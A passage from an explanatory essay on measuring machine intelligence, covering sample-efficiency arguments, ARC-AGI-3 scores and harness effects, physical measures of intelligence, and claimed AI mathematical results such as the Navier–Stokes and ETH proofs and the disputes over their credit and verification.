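A more serious objection is that the law describes one kind of training, in which a model reads its text about once and learns to predict the next token. Patel says different constants would not change the nature of the result, and the formula above supports this. But a different training method could change the formula. Kim and colleagues matched the standard method with about a fifth of the text by using strong weight decay and ensembles, though only on small training sets. The law also doesn't cover how many examples an already trained model needs to learn a new game. Patel's calculation is therefore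 good evidence that enlarging current models won't make them as sample-efficient as people, but it does not rule out other ways of reaching that efficiency.

### Evolution and the senses

Another objection is that evolution gave people a head start, so a newborn corresponds to a model already trained for billions of years. Patel answers that the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, of which 1% to 2% codes for proteins, while the weights of a leading model take up terabytes. Evolution could have found a good learning procedure and good goals for it, but the genome is too small to store the learned connections.

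This shows that genes can't encode everything an adult knows. They could still provide a large head start, because a few well-chosen assumptions can greatly reduce how much must be learned. For example, a tendency to see the world as separate objects might take little space in the genome and spare a child years of learning. In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues showed how much players rely on such assumptions by disguising the objects in a simple video game. When players could no longer recognize things like ladders and monsters, the time they took to finish rose from about 2 minutes to more than 20. The experiment doesn't separate what players were born with from what they had learned as children.

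Patel's second answer is more convincing. If initial training on trillions of tokens makes up for a model's lack of evolution, the trained model should pick up further skills as quickly as an educated adult. Someone who can already program, for example, doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language.

People also learn from sight, sound and touch. Patel estimates that these senses bring a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, which would narrow the gap considerably. But he argues that people born blind or deaf miss much of this information and are just as intelligent. He adds that deaf people who sign and read take in far less language than 200 million tokens, which is doubtful because signed conversation conveys ideas about as fast as speech. A blind child also still handles objects, hears them fall and tries things out. So a person can do without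 one of these senses, but sensory experience as a whole may still contribute a lot.

### Games without instructions

A test can measure sample efficiency more directly if it puts every solver in the same unfamiliar situation and counts how much experience each one needs. Chollet's original grid puzzles did not count this, because each came with a small, fixed number of examples. Neither did ARC-AGI-2, a harder set released in March 2025, whose puzzles take people about 300 seconds on average, compared with 30 seconds for the original set.

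ARC Prize published the cost of each solution in dollars. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 contest solved 24% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.20 per puzzle. In December 2025, ARC Prize listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 37.6% and $2.20 per puzzle. According to Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had passed 90% by July 2026, at a negligible cost per puzzle.

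The dollar figures don't account for the practice a model had beforehand. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Google's Gemini 3, while solving a puzzle, wrote that green was 3 and magenta was 6. This is the usual color code for ARC puzzles, but the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the name of the test, so the model had probably seen a lot of ARC material in training. Developers can also train a model on millions of similar puzzles generated by another model. Under Chollet's formula, both kinds of training would reduce the credit a model gets for solving the next puzzle.

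In March 2026 ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, which consists of games instead of puzzles. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move, or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the controls do or how to win. The first level is easy enough to teach the basic idea, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols, and the designers rejected any game too similar to another. One check was whether a single program at most half as long as two separate solutions could solve both games. *Schema* (2026) counts 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones that ARC Prize uses for its own evaluations, and 55 private ones for its contest.

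A system's score for a level is

(h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

Here h is the median number of actions among people who completed the level, and a is the number the system took. Thinking and running programs do not count as actions. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that a system that takes twice the human number of actions scores 25%. One that takes ten times the human number scores 1%. An unfinished level scores zero, and later levels count for more. A total of 1% could therefore mean that a system finished every level but took far more actions than people did, or that it finished almost none.

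These are the results on the semi-private games with ARC Prize's standard software:

| Model | Reported in 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | March | Below 1% |
| GPT-5.5 | By July | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | By July | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% |

At launch, ARC Prize compared systems with the second-best of ten people and capped the score for each level at 100%, according to The Decoder. The later rule is more generous, but it can't explain a rise of this size.

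People have solved every ARC-AGI-3 game, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official records that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. Players who get stuck earn nothing for the remaining levels, and slow players lose credit on the levels they finish.

### Where the measured system ends

To play a game, a language model needs a harness, software that shows it each frame, sends its chosen action to the game, and controls what the model sees on its next turn. In July OpenAI examined the harness behind GPT-5.6 Sol's low score and found that it caused the model to lose track of its progress in two ways. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again from a list of past moves and brief notes. It also deleted the oldest messages once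 the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, which is room for at most about 40 frames.

OpenAI replaced these with settings from its own products, which keep the reasoning and summarize a long conversation instead of cutting it off. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote only about a sixth as much. Chollet's response, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, was to accept settings that are open to every customer and were not developed for the test. He still rejected any harness that contained knowledge of the test's format. (The comparison in that title is not like for like, because OpenAI's 38.3% comes from the public games and Opus 5's 30.2% from the semi-private ones.)

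ARC Prize then tested GPT-6 Astra in both ways. In its Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and total cost for several levels of reasoning effort, including these (with costs rounded to the nearest thousand dollars):

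| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* stresses that Astra scored 34 percentage points higher with the adapter and no reasoning than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. But the headline overstates the harness's role. Similar settings had brought GPT-5.6 Sol only to 38.3% on the public games, so the newer model must account for much of the difference.

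In the standard harness, Astra did worse with a little reasoning than with none. Perhaps a model that can't reason privately puts more of its thinking into the notes, which carry over to the next turn. If so, the harness partly tests how well a model writes notes for itself. ARC Prize defends the requirement because it gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and thinks a future system with general intelligence should be able to cope with it.

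Identical software is a reasonable rule for ranking models against each other, but the adapter seems fairer for comparing a model with people, because the human players could remember their thoughts from earlier moves. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness, where it could write and execute code. In a maze game it wrote separate programs to find paths, handle combat and predict where the patrols would go. The people in the study had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its software.

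With the adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Leading models tended either to misunderstand a game or, once they understood it, to play it about as efficiently as people. ARC Prize had expected even a model that could finish the games to need much more exploration than people do. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, because the games are small and predictable and have fixed goals, unlike most of the world.

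The number of actions is also a poor measure of what it costs to choose them. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. Astra therefore cost about 27 times as much per game, though it did better than the typical tester on number of actions. ARC Prize also estimated that the energy a tester's brain used, at 20 watts, would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game as electricity. That figure isn't directly comparable with Astra's cost, because OpenAI's price covers chips and staff as well as electricity.

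### Rating a learner and rating a trained model

Patel finds that models need vastly more experience than people, while ARC Prize finds that one model, Astra, needs less. Both findings can be right, because Patel rates a learning algorithm that starts from random weights and ARC Prize rates a trained model. Astra's training may have included far more text than any person could read, but ARC Prize's score counts only what Astra did after the game began.

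Genewein and colleagues draw the same distinction for universal intelligence. AIXI, the ideal agent in that theory, is a learning algorithm, so they say it should be compared with a language model's architecture and training algorithm. The rating should cover the learner's whole lifetime, including its early mistakes. A trained model can be compared with AIXI only if AIXI first receives the same training data.

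Suppose a company uses one algorithm to train two models, one on chess games and the other on a library of books. The two models will perform very differently on a law exam. Rating the models would reflect the company's choice of data, so rating the algorithm itself would require measuring what it achieves across many possible sets of experience.

Comparisons with people can easily confuse learning from nothing with learning after earlier training. A teenager's 20 hours behind the wheel measure how quickly an already trained person learns, so they are a poor comparison for a car's control program that starts from nothing. Patel makes the comparison consistent by adding the teenager's earlier 16 years. ARC Prize compares trained models with adults, which is also consistent, but its result doesn't show whether the model or the person learned more from each hour of past experience.

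Customers mostly care about the trained model. Patel points out that a company pays for training once and can spread the cost over billions of sessions, so even a very inefficient learner can be profitable at common tasks. Learning efficiency matters more for work in which new problems keep coming up, because nobody can collect thousands of examples of them in advance.

### Search compared with chance

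In 2025 Robert Chis-Ciure and the biologist Michael Levin turned an idea like Newell and Simon's, that intelligence saves search, into a number:

K = log₁₀(cost of blind search / cost of the agent's search)

Blind search is a random walk through the possible states until one solves the problem. If that takes 10,000 steps on average and an agent takes 100, K is 2. Each additional point of K means another tenfold reduction in steps compared with blind search.

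Chis-Ciure and Levin wanted a measure that could apply to organisms without brains. They applied it to models of amoebas moving toward a chemical and flatworms regrowing their heads in water containing barium. Barium makes a flatworm's head fall apart, but the worm can grow a new one that tolerates barium, although its ancestors probably never encountered it. In both cases, they estimated that the organism did far better than a random walk. These estimates combine observations with assumptions about what a blind search would look like, and researchers can't check the flatworm estimate by making a worm try genes at random.

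K depends heavily on the researcher's assumptions. Suppose a worm survives by switching each of 20 genes to the right setting, on or off. There are about a million combinations. If the researcher decides that the blind search must also set 20 other genes correctly, the number rises to about a trillion and K goes up by 6, although the worm has done nothing different. The researcher has to choose the set of possibilities, as with the reference machine in the Legg-Hutter formula.

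Games make the choice easier because they have a fixed list of actions. While developing ARC-AGI-3, its designers ran random players for a million steps and required that these players beat no level after the first. If blind search takes a million actions on such a level, a person who finishes in 50 has a K of 4.3, and a model that finishes in 25 has a K of 4.6. The action score would give the person 100% and the model the maximum of 115%. On either scale, the person and the model are much closer to each other than to chance.

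### Work and useful structure per unit of energy

Searching fewer possibilities usually saves energy, but two systems that take the same steps can use very different amounts. Several researchers have therefore tried to define intelligence in physical terms. They start from Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature.

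*Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (Fagan, 2026) defines intelligence as goal-directed work divided by the amount of information that the agent processes irreversibly. Processing is irreversible when it destroys a distinction, as when a memory cell is reset to 0 whatever it held before. To find the work an agent is responsible for, Fagan compares what happened with what would have happened if the agent had been passive. Somebody who opens a gate so that water turns a mill therefore gets credit for the milling, even if opening the gate took little effort, while somebody who only watches an avalanche gets no credit for it.

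Under this definition, a controller that opens the gate at the right moment after erasing 10 bits is ten times as intelligent as one that erases 100 bits to do the same work. But either controller would score higher on a larger river, and a mathematician who proves a theorem may score low because she does almost no physical work on the outside world. Fagan includes a step to isolate the part of an agent's effect that serves its goal, but somebody has to specify the goal and how to express it as work.

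Fagan also proposes drawing the smallest boundary around an agent that makes it most efficient. Under this rule, Astra's boundary would include the memory software if that increased the useful work by more than it increased the information processed. The rule is clearer than a debate over which harness is fair, but applying it would require physical measurements that ARC Prize's tests do not provide.

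*Intelligence as Useful Structure* puts knowledge in place of work. A system's useful structure, C, is the number of bits that its internal state reveals about the future conditions that matter for its goal, beyond what its recent observations already reveal. Its efficiency as a learner is

gain in C / energy dissipated while learning

A small example shows what counts as useful. An agent sees two random bits on each of eight occasions, and only the first bit determines the right action. The paper compares three agents:

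| What the agent stores | Bits stored | Useful bits | Energy, in units of the Landauer minimum | Useful bits per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first bit | 1 | 1 | 16 | 0.063 |
| Both bits | 2 | 1 | 24 | 0.042 |
| The second bit | 1 | 0 | 16 | 0 |

The first two agents perform equally well in training, but the second uses energy on a bit it does not need. The third uses as much energy as the first but learns nothing of value. A measure that counted all stored information would rank the second agent highest.

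The energy figures are calculated by assuming two or three erasures per occasion, each using the theoretical minimum energy. Real chips use many orders of magnitude more, and the amount depends heavily on their design. The paper proposes training several kinds of network on the same hardware, measuring the electricity used, and testing whether useful structure predicts performance on new tasks better than size or energy use does. The electricity is easy to measure, but useful structure is difficult because researchers would have to estimate what information billions of weights contain about the part of the world that matters for a goal.

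The formula measures learning, so a model whose weights no longer change scores zero however capable it is. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* therefore assesses such a model separately, by the structure it already has and the share of environments in which it succeeds. The distinction between a learner and a trained model applies here too, and it is a reason not to combine everything in one number.

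Even for learners, the ranking depends on which cost we count. Suppose two systems learn to recognize a disease in medical scans and reach the same accuracy (the figures are invented):

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled scans needed | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| Energy used in training | 500 kWh | 20 kWh |

System A trains a large ensemble and processes each scan many times, while System B is a small network that processes each scan once. A is 50 times as data-efficient as B, but B is 25 times as energy-efficient as A.

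Converting data and energy use to money gives a single ranking, but only for one set of prices. If a specialist charges $5 to label a scan and electricity costs $0.20 per kWh, A costs $5,100 to train and B costs about $250,000. A hospital that already has 50,000 labeled scans pays only for electricity, so A costs $100 and B costs $4.

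## Results that no person had found, 2023 to November 2026

People had already solved the ARC-AGI-3 games and can label medical scans, so success at such tasks does not show that a system has found anything new. Evidence of new findings has to come from open problems, and most of it so far comes from mathematics and computer science, where a verifier can accept an answer that nobody had before.

### Programs that write and score programs

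In 2023 Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind described FunSearch, which uses a language model to search for programs. A person first writes an evaluator, which runs a program and scores its output, and an outline of the program with one function left blank. The system then repeats three steps:

1. The language model reads a few of the best versions of the function so far and writes a new one.
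2. The evaluator runs the new version and scores the result, or discards it if it fails.
3. The system stores the good versions and picks from them for the next prompt.

The model's weights never change, so the improvement comes from the growing store of programs.

One problem given to FunSearch generalizes the card game Set. Each card has four features with three possible values each, so there are 81 cards. Three cards form a "set" if each feature is either the same on all three or different on all three. Players can lay out at most 20 cards without a set among them. With eight features there are 3⁸, or 6,561, cards, and the largest previously known collection without a set had 496. FunSearch wrote a program that builds one with 512. Any two cards determine the third card of their set, so a computer can confirm the result in a moment by checking 130,816 pairs.

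AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind introduced in 2025, applies the same idea to whole programs and uses stronger models. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The method taught in school takes 64, and one that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. Other methods needed no more than 48, but they assume that xy equals yx, so they fail when the entries are themselves matrices. Saving one multiplication matters because programmers can split a large matrix into blocks and repeat the saving at each level. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices this way involves six levels, so it takes 48⁶ multiplications instead of 49⁶, or about 12% fewer.

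These results are small, but the systems clearly went beyond the best results people had found. Both problems also allow partial credit, which helps a search. A collection of 480 cards is better than one of 450, whereas a proof with one false step usually gets no credit.

### Known answers and open problems

FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research organization Epoch AI, consists of very hard mathematics problems whose answers its writers already know, so solving one does not produce an answer that no person had found. When its hardest level, Tier 4, launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems in September 2026, then solved the only problem that no model had solved before.

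Epoch AI also has a set of 68 open problems from the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. In a fixed-budget run in September 2026, AI solved 2 of them, or about 3%. The 3% is consistent with the FrontierMath percentage because somebody could already solve each FrontierMath problem before it entered the benchmark, while an open problem may need an idea that nobody has had, or may have no solution of the kind people are looking for.

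The Erdős run is useful because it includes the failures. Companies usually announce what their models solved without saying how many problems the models attempted. On October 6, for example, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. We cannot calculate a success rate without knowing what else the models attempted. OpenAI's own panel of mathematical advisers later recommended that AI companies publish information on how they select problems, according to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*.

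### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For a fluid of constant density, the main one is

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f

Here u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity, and f is an external force, such as stirring. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the equations the subject of one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems. The question is whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. According to The Week's *Proof*, the mathematician Alain Connes said at the time that the seven problems were "totally inaccessible to computers".

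The official problem consists of four statements, and a proof of any one of them settles it. Statements A and B say that without an external force, a smooth flow always stays smooth. Statements C and D say that a flow can break down under some smooth force. A and C concern infinite space, while B and D concern a flow that repeats in space. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced a proof of C and D. In the proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid that starts at rest. A vortex then gets longer, thinner and faster until its speed becomes infinite, while the fluid's total energy stays finite.

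The proof therefore assumes an external force, f, and leaves open whether a fluid without one can break down. Even with a force, the problem is harder than it sounds. One can take any flow that breaks down, put it into the equation, and define f as whatever is left over, but that f will normally become infinite too. The proof needed a flow whose terms in the equation grow without limit but cancel so precisely that f stays smooth.

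OpenAI used an unreleased model that it considers much more capable than GPT-6 Astra. On September 1, after hearing rumors that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, its staff set groups of agents to work on all the open ones. For Navier–Stokes, they asked some groups to prove A or B and others to prove C or D. Nearly 100 agents also worked on the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, and showed in about 50 hours that an unforced flow can break down under those equations. Staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. Staff also used Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on.

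The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes, roughly 650 times Patel's estimate of how many a person takes in by adulthood. OpenAI researchers put the cost in the millions of dollars, according to Science News' *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy*.

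The Week quotes a complaint from *Wired* that OpenAI used "brute force", which fairly describes the cost but not the search. If the 166-page paper is about 100,000 tokens long, the agents' whole output was long enough to hold 1.3 million drafts of that length. Even with only two choices for each token, there would be 2^100,000 possible drafts, so the agents must have been extremely selective about what they tried.

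### The dispute over unpublished work

The mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed the general approach, which uses an external force to make equations break down. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, had been extending it using AI models, including OpenAI's. Just before OpenAI's announcement, they published results for three related systems, including the Euler equations with a force. Stan (2026) notes in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof* that Buckmaster and Alpöge released Lean code with their papers, while OpenAI had so far only described its result to reporters. OpenAI soon published its own proof and code.

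In *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, Howlett reports Buckmaster's allegation that OpenAI had learned of the pair's progress and adopted their method. OpenAI denied this, and its researcher Sébastien Bubeck said the company had not used the pair's prompts, models or proof. OpenAI acknowledges that the pair solved the forced Euler problem first, and states that neither its staff nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. It also says it can't rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely. Outsiders can't check either statement.

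The dispute matters for credit, and Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raises the question of whether researchers can safely use such companies' tools for unpublished work. It matters less for whether a machine went beyond human knowledge, because Buckmaster and Alpöge had published no proof for Navier–Stokes itself. But the agents had more than the problem statement to work with, since they could read published work in the field in a stored copy of the internet. The rumor also suggested to OpenAI's staff that such problems were within reach. This kind of information is valuable in chess too, where a combination is much easier to find in a puzzle labeled "White to win" than in a game.

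### What a proof checker certifies

In Lean, definitions, theorems and proofs are all computer code, and a small core program checks the proofs. If it accepts a proof, the formal theorem is true, unless the core has a bug or somebody has added a false axiom. Cook (2026) points out in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that writing such proofs was extremely tedious until very recently. A model that can formalize a 166-page argument in 17 hours removes much of that labor.

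The checker doesn't verify that the formal theorem means what people think it means. In Lean's main library, for example, 1/0 equals 0. This convention is harmless to people who know about it, but it can make a formal statement that involves division differ slightly in meaning from the ordinary version. A person who understands the subject still has to read the definitions and the final statement, though this takes far less work than checking the whole proof.

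The checker also does not certify a separate proof written in English. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with a simple theorem:

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1

GPT-6 Astra was given a faulty English proof that factored the left side as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and was asked for a Lean version. At x = 0 this factorization gives −1, while the original expression gives +1. The model returned a valid Lean proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), but the English proof was still wrong.

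In October, Bastounis and colleagues reported similar mismatches between the paper and the Lean code in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes material. One estimate in the paper bounds a function's derivatives using four more derivatives of another function, while the closest estimate in the Lean code needs five. In a second case, both the estimate and the argument differ. They conclude that the Lean code does not guarantee that the paper is right, so mathematicians should review it like any other paper. They do not claim that the paper is wrong.

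Hansen himself thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two different proofs. The mismatch is therefore weak evidence against the theorem, but it is a problem for anybody who wants to learn from the result, because the computer did not check the readable version.

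Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve, because mathematical English is ambiguous. This claim is about all possible texts and does not rule out experts checking a particular theorem.

### Kakeya and local smoothing

OpenAI announced three more results on October 26. The one in mathematics concerns the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. It says that a wave can focus very strongly, but only briefly, so at a typical moment it is much less concentrated. If it is true in every dimension, then so is the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns sets that contain a line segment of length 1 in every direction. Such a set can have zero volume, but the Kakeya conjecture says it must have the full dimension of the space around it, so in three dimensions it can't be as thin as a surface.

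People had already proved important parts. 杨's Chinese-language report (2026), *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, credits Guth, Wang and Zhang with local smoothing in two dimensions in 2019, and Wang and Zahl with the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions in 2025. OpenAI's model produced a proof for all dimensions on October 18, and the Lean version was ready the next day. The key step introduces a new auxiliary equation. If specialists confirm that nobody had used anything like it, the step would be more relevant to the "abstraction barrier" than a longer version of a known argument. OpenAI released the proof for anyone to examine, and the main check on it so far is OpenAI's own Lean formalization.

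### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The second result is in computer science. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values for n variables satisfies a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c", each with up to three variables. There are 2ⁿ possible choices. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is the conjecture that, for some fixed number δ above zero, every method needs at least about 2^(δn) steps on the hardest cases. A method that needed only 2^√n steps, for example, would refute it. Hundreds of papers assume ETH to show that other problems are hard.

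On October 16, OpenAI's model found a proof that the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) is false. ETH is the conjecture that certain logic problems can't be solved in less than exponential time, and the proof describes an algorithm that counts all the solutions of such a problem faster than that. Anthropic also announced a disproof by its own model, according to The News' *AI models challenge one of Computer Science’s biggest assumptions*. The result would be surprising but not unthinkable, since Ryan Williams had long doubted ETH. He is organizing a review with Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped propose the hypothesis.

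The algorithm has no practical use. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used the original paper's figures to calculate that even the better of the algorithm's two versions tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. The observable universe contains about 2^266 atoms. This does not count against the theorem, because ETH concerns what happens as inputs grow without limit, but it shows that a new mathematical result may bring no new practical ability.

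Szeider also checked the formal statement in Lean and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, though for a somewhat weaker bound than the one in the paper, which is still enough to refute ETH. He did not judge the proof. The three reviewers wrote that their involvement should not count as certification, and as of November 7, *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026) still described the matter as unsettled. In their revised report, Genewein and colleagues call the two companies' results "candidate refutations".

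### Yang–Mills theory

The third result is in mathematical physics. Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four known forces, and its predictions agree extremely well with experiment. Another Millennium problem is to prove that the theory exists as a consistent mathematical object, without approximations, and that it has a "mass gap", meaning that it predicts no massless particles.

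OpenAI claimed to have proved the first part, existence, and related results, but not the mass gap. It gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists instead of publishing it. The committee first had to compare the definitions in about a million lines of Lean code with standard ones (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*). On November 10 its members said they were satisfied that the model had proved existence, though they did not claim to fully understand the written proof.

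The proof builds on methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem statement, told Mint that Balaban's program had no obvious obstacles but was very complicated. "If there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s," he said. He called the proof a very important milestone. For the mass gap, he knows of no comparable human work to build on, and he guesses that a proof is "pretty far off". On his account, the model completed a construction that people knew how to begin, and its main advantage over them may have been that it could do more work.

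On November 25 the committee released all the material it had and reported two shortcomings. The formal theorem that OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to show that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. Lean would have accepted the weaker theorem anyway, which shows the limits of a proof checker. Douglas and colleagues had to write stronger tests, which the submission passed. They also found that OpenAI's material did not properly credit the earlier work behind the construction.

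Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, rejects the claim that this solves half of the Millennium problem. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, he points out that the official statement excludes proofs of "weak existence" unless they establish further properties of the theory. A weak proof shows that a sequence of approximations must have a limit, but reveals little about the limit. Woit argues that OpenAI's proof is of this kind. His objection concerns whether the formal theorem is strong enough for the official problem, and does not contradict the committee's finding that the theorem is valid.

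OpenAI had also claimed proofs for the theory of quarks and for a "unified completion" of the Standard Model, physicists' theory of the known particles. The committee's assessments of both were still highly incomplete in late November, according to Woit's *The Shepherds Release the Flock*. Woit objects that the unified completion has no Higgs field, an essential part of the Standard Model, and he sees few new ideas in the material as a whole.

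### Weaker cases outside mathematics

Results are harder to judge when no program can check them. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) tested agents on two unpublished research questions from work for NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. Agents using Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two cases can't establish a general limit, and newer models have appeared since. But the study separates carrying out research from judging whether the outcome is worth anything, two skills that a system can combine when it has a proof checker.

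In September Anthropic announced that Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system, Reuters reported. The *New York Times* then reported that a research group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If the group's account is right, Claude may have contributed, but its result was not independent of unpublished human knowledge. The dispute resembles the one over Navier–Stokes, except that anyone can check OpenAI's theorem by running its Lean code, while the enzyme case depends on laboratory evidence and records of what people told Claude.

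### What people still supplied

All of these systems began with models that had learned from human text. The table lists the other human inputs.

| Result | Earlier human work | What people provided | How people can tell whether it is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch's 512 cards | Smaller collections, up to 496 | The evaluator and an outline of the program | A program checks every pair |
| AlphaEvolve's 48 multiplications | Strassen's method | The evaluator and a starting program | Algebra confirms the formula |
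| Navier–Stokes | Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's approach | The choice of problems, and guidance during the search | Lean, plus a human reading of the statement |
| Local smoothing and Kakeya | Partial proofs from 2019 and 2025 | The conjectures | Lean, plus a human reading of the statement |
| ETH | Decades of research on 3-SAT | The hypothesis | Lean, plus an unfinished expert review |
| Yang–Mills existence | Balaban's methods | The problem, and stronger tests of the result | Lean, plus the committee's tests |
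| Kirgis and colleagues' two cases | Published machine learning research | The research questions | The original authors' judgement |
| Enzyme system | Four years of study, by the Copenhagen group's account | The group's unpublished findings, by the same account | Laboratory evidence |

### Training on text from before a discovery

Earlier human work makes it hard to tell how much a model contributed. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed controlling for this by training a model only on text from before 1911 and testing whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. A 1911 cutoff is fairer than one before Newton because Einstein had by then published special relativity and the principle that gravity and acceleration cannot be told apart locally. Astronomers had also measured a small shift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not explain.

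As far as is publicly known, nobody has run this test with a model as capable as today's best. Researchers at the University of Zurich have trained Ranke-4B, a family of small models, on historical text, with a separate version for each of several cutoff years starting with 1913. They built the models mainly to study how people in the past thought. Each model has 4 billion parameters, and the historical training text totals about 80 billion tokens.

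The small supply of old text is a serious difficulty. Under the Chinchilla formula with the 2024 constants, the shortage of text adds about 0.21 to the penalty when training on 80 billion tokens, compared with about 0.04 for 10 trillion. A model that failed to find general relativity might simply be poor. Developers could train it further with synthetic data or reinforcement learning, but they would have to avoid using a modern model, because its training data includes the theory.

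A success would be much more informative, provided that no later knowledge had leaked to the model. Old books often survive in later editions with modern introductions, and libraries sometimes record the wrong date. The experimenters could also give the answer away by asking about curved space, or by rewarding the model for moving closer to Einstein's ideas. It would be safer to reward the model for accurately predicting measurements from before the cutoff, such as those of Mercury's orbit. The experimenters could then test the resulting theory against a later measurement, such as how far the Sun bends starlight, which astronomers first observed during an eclipse in 1919.
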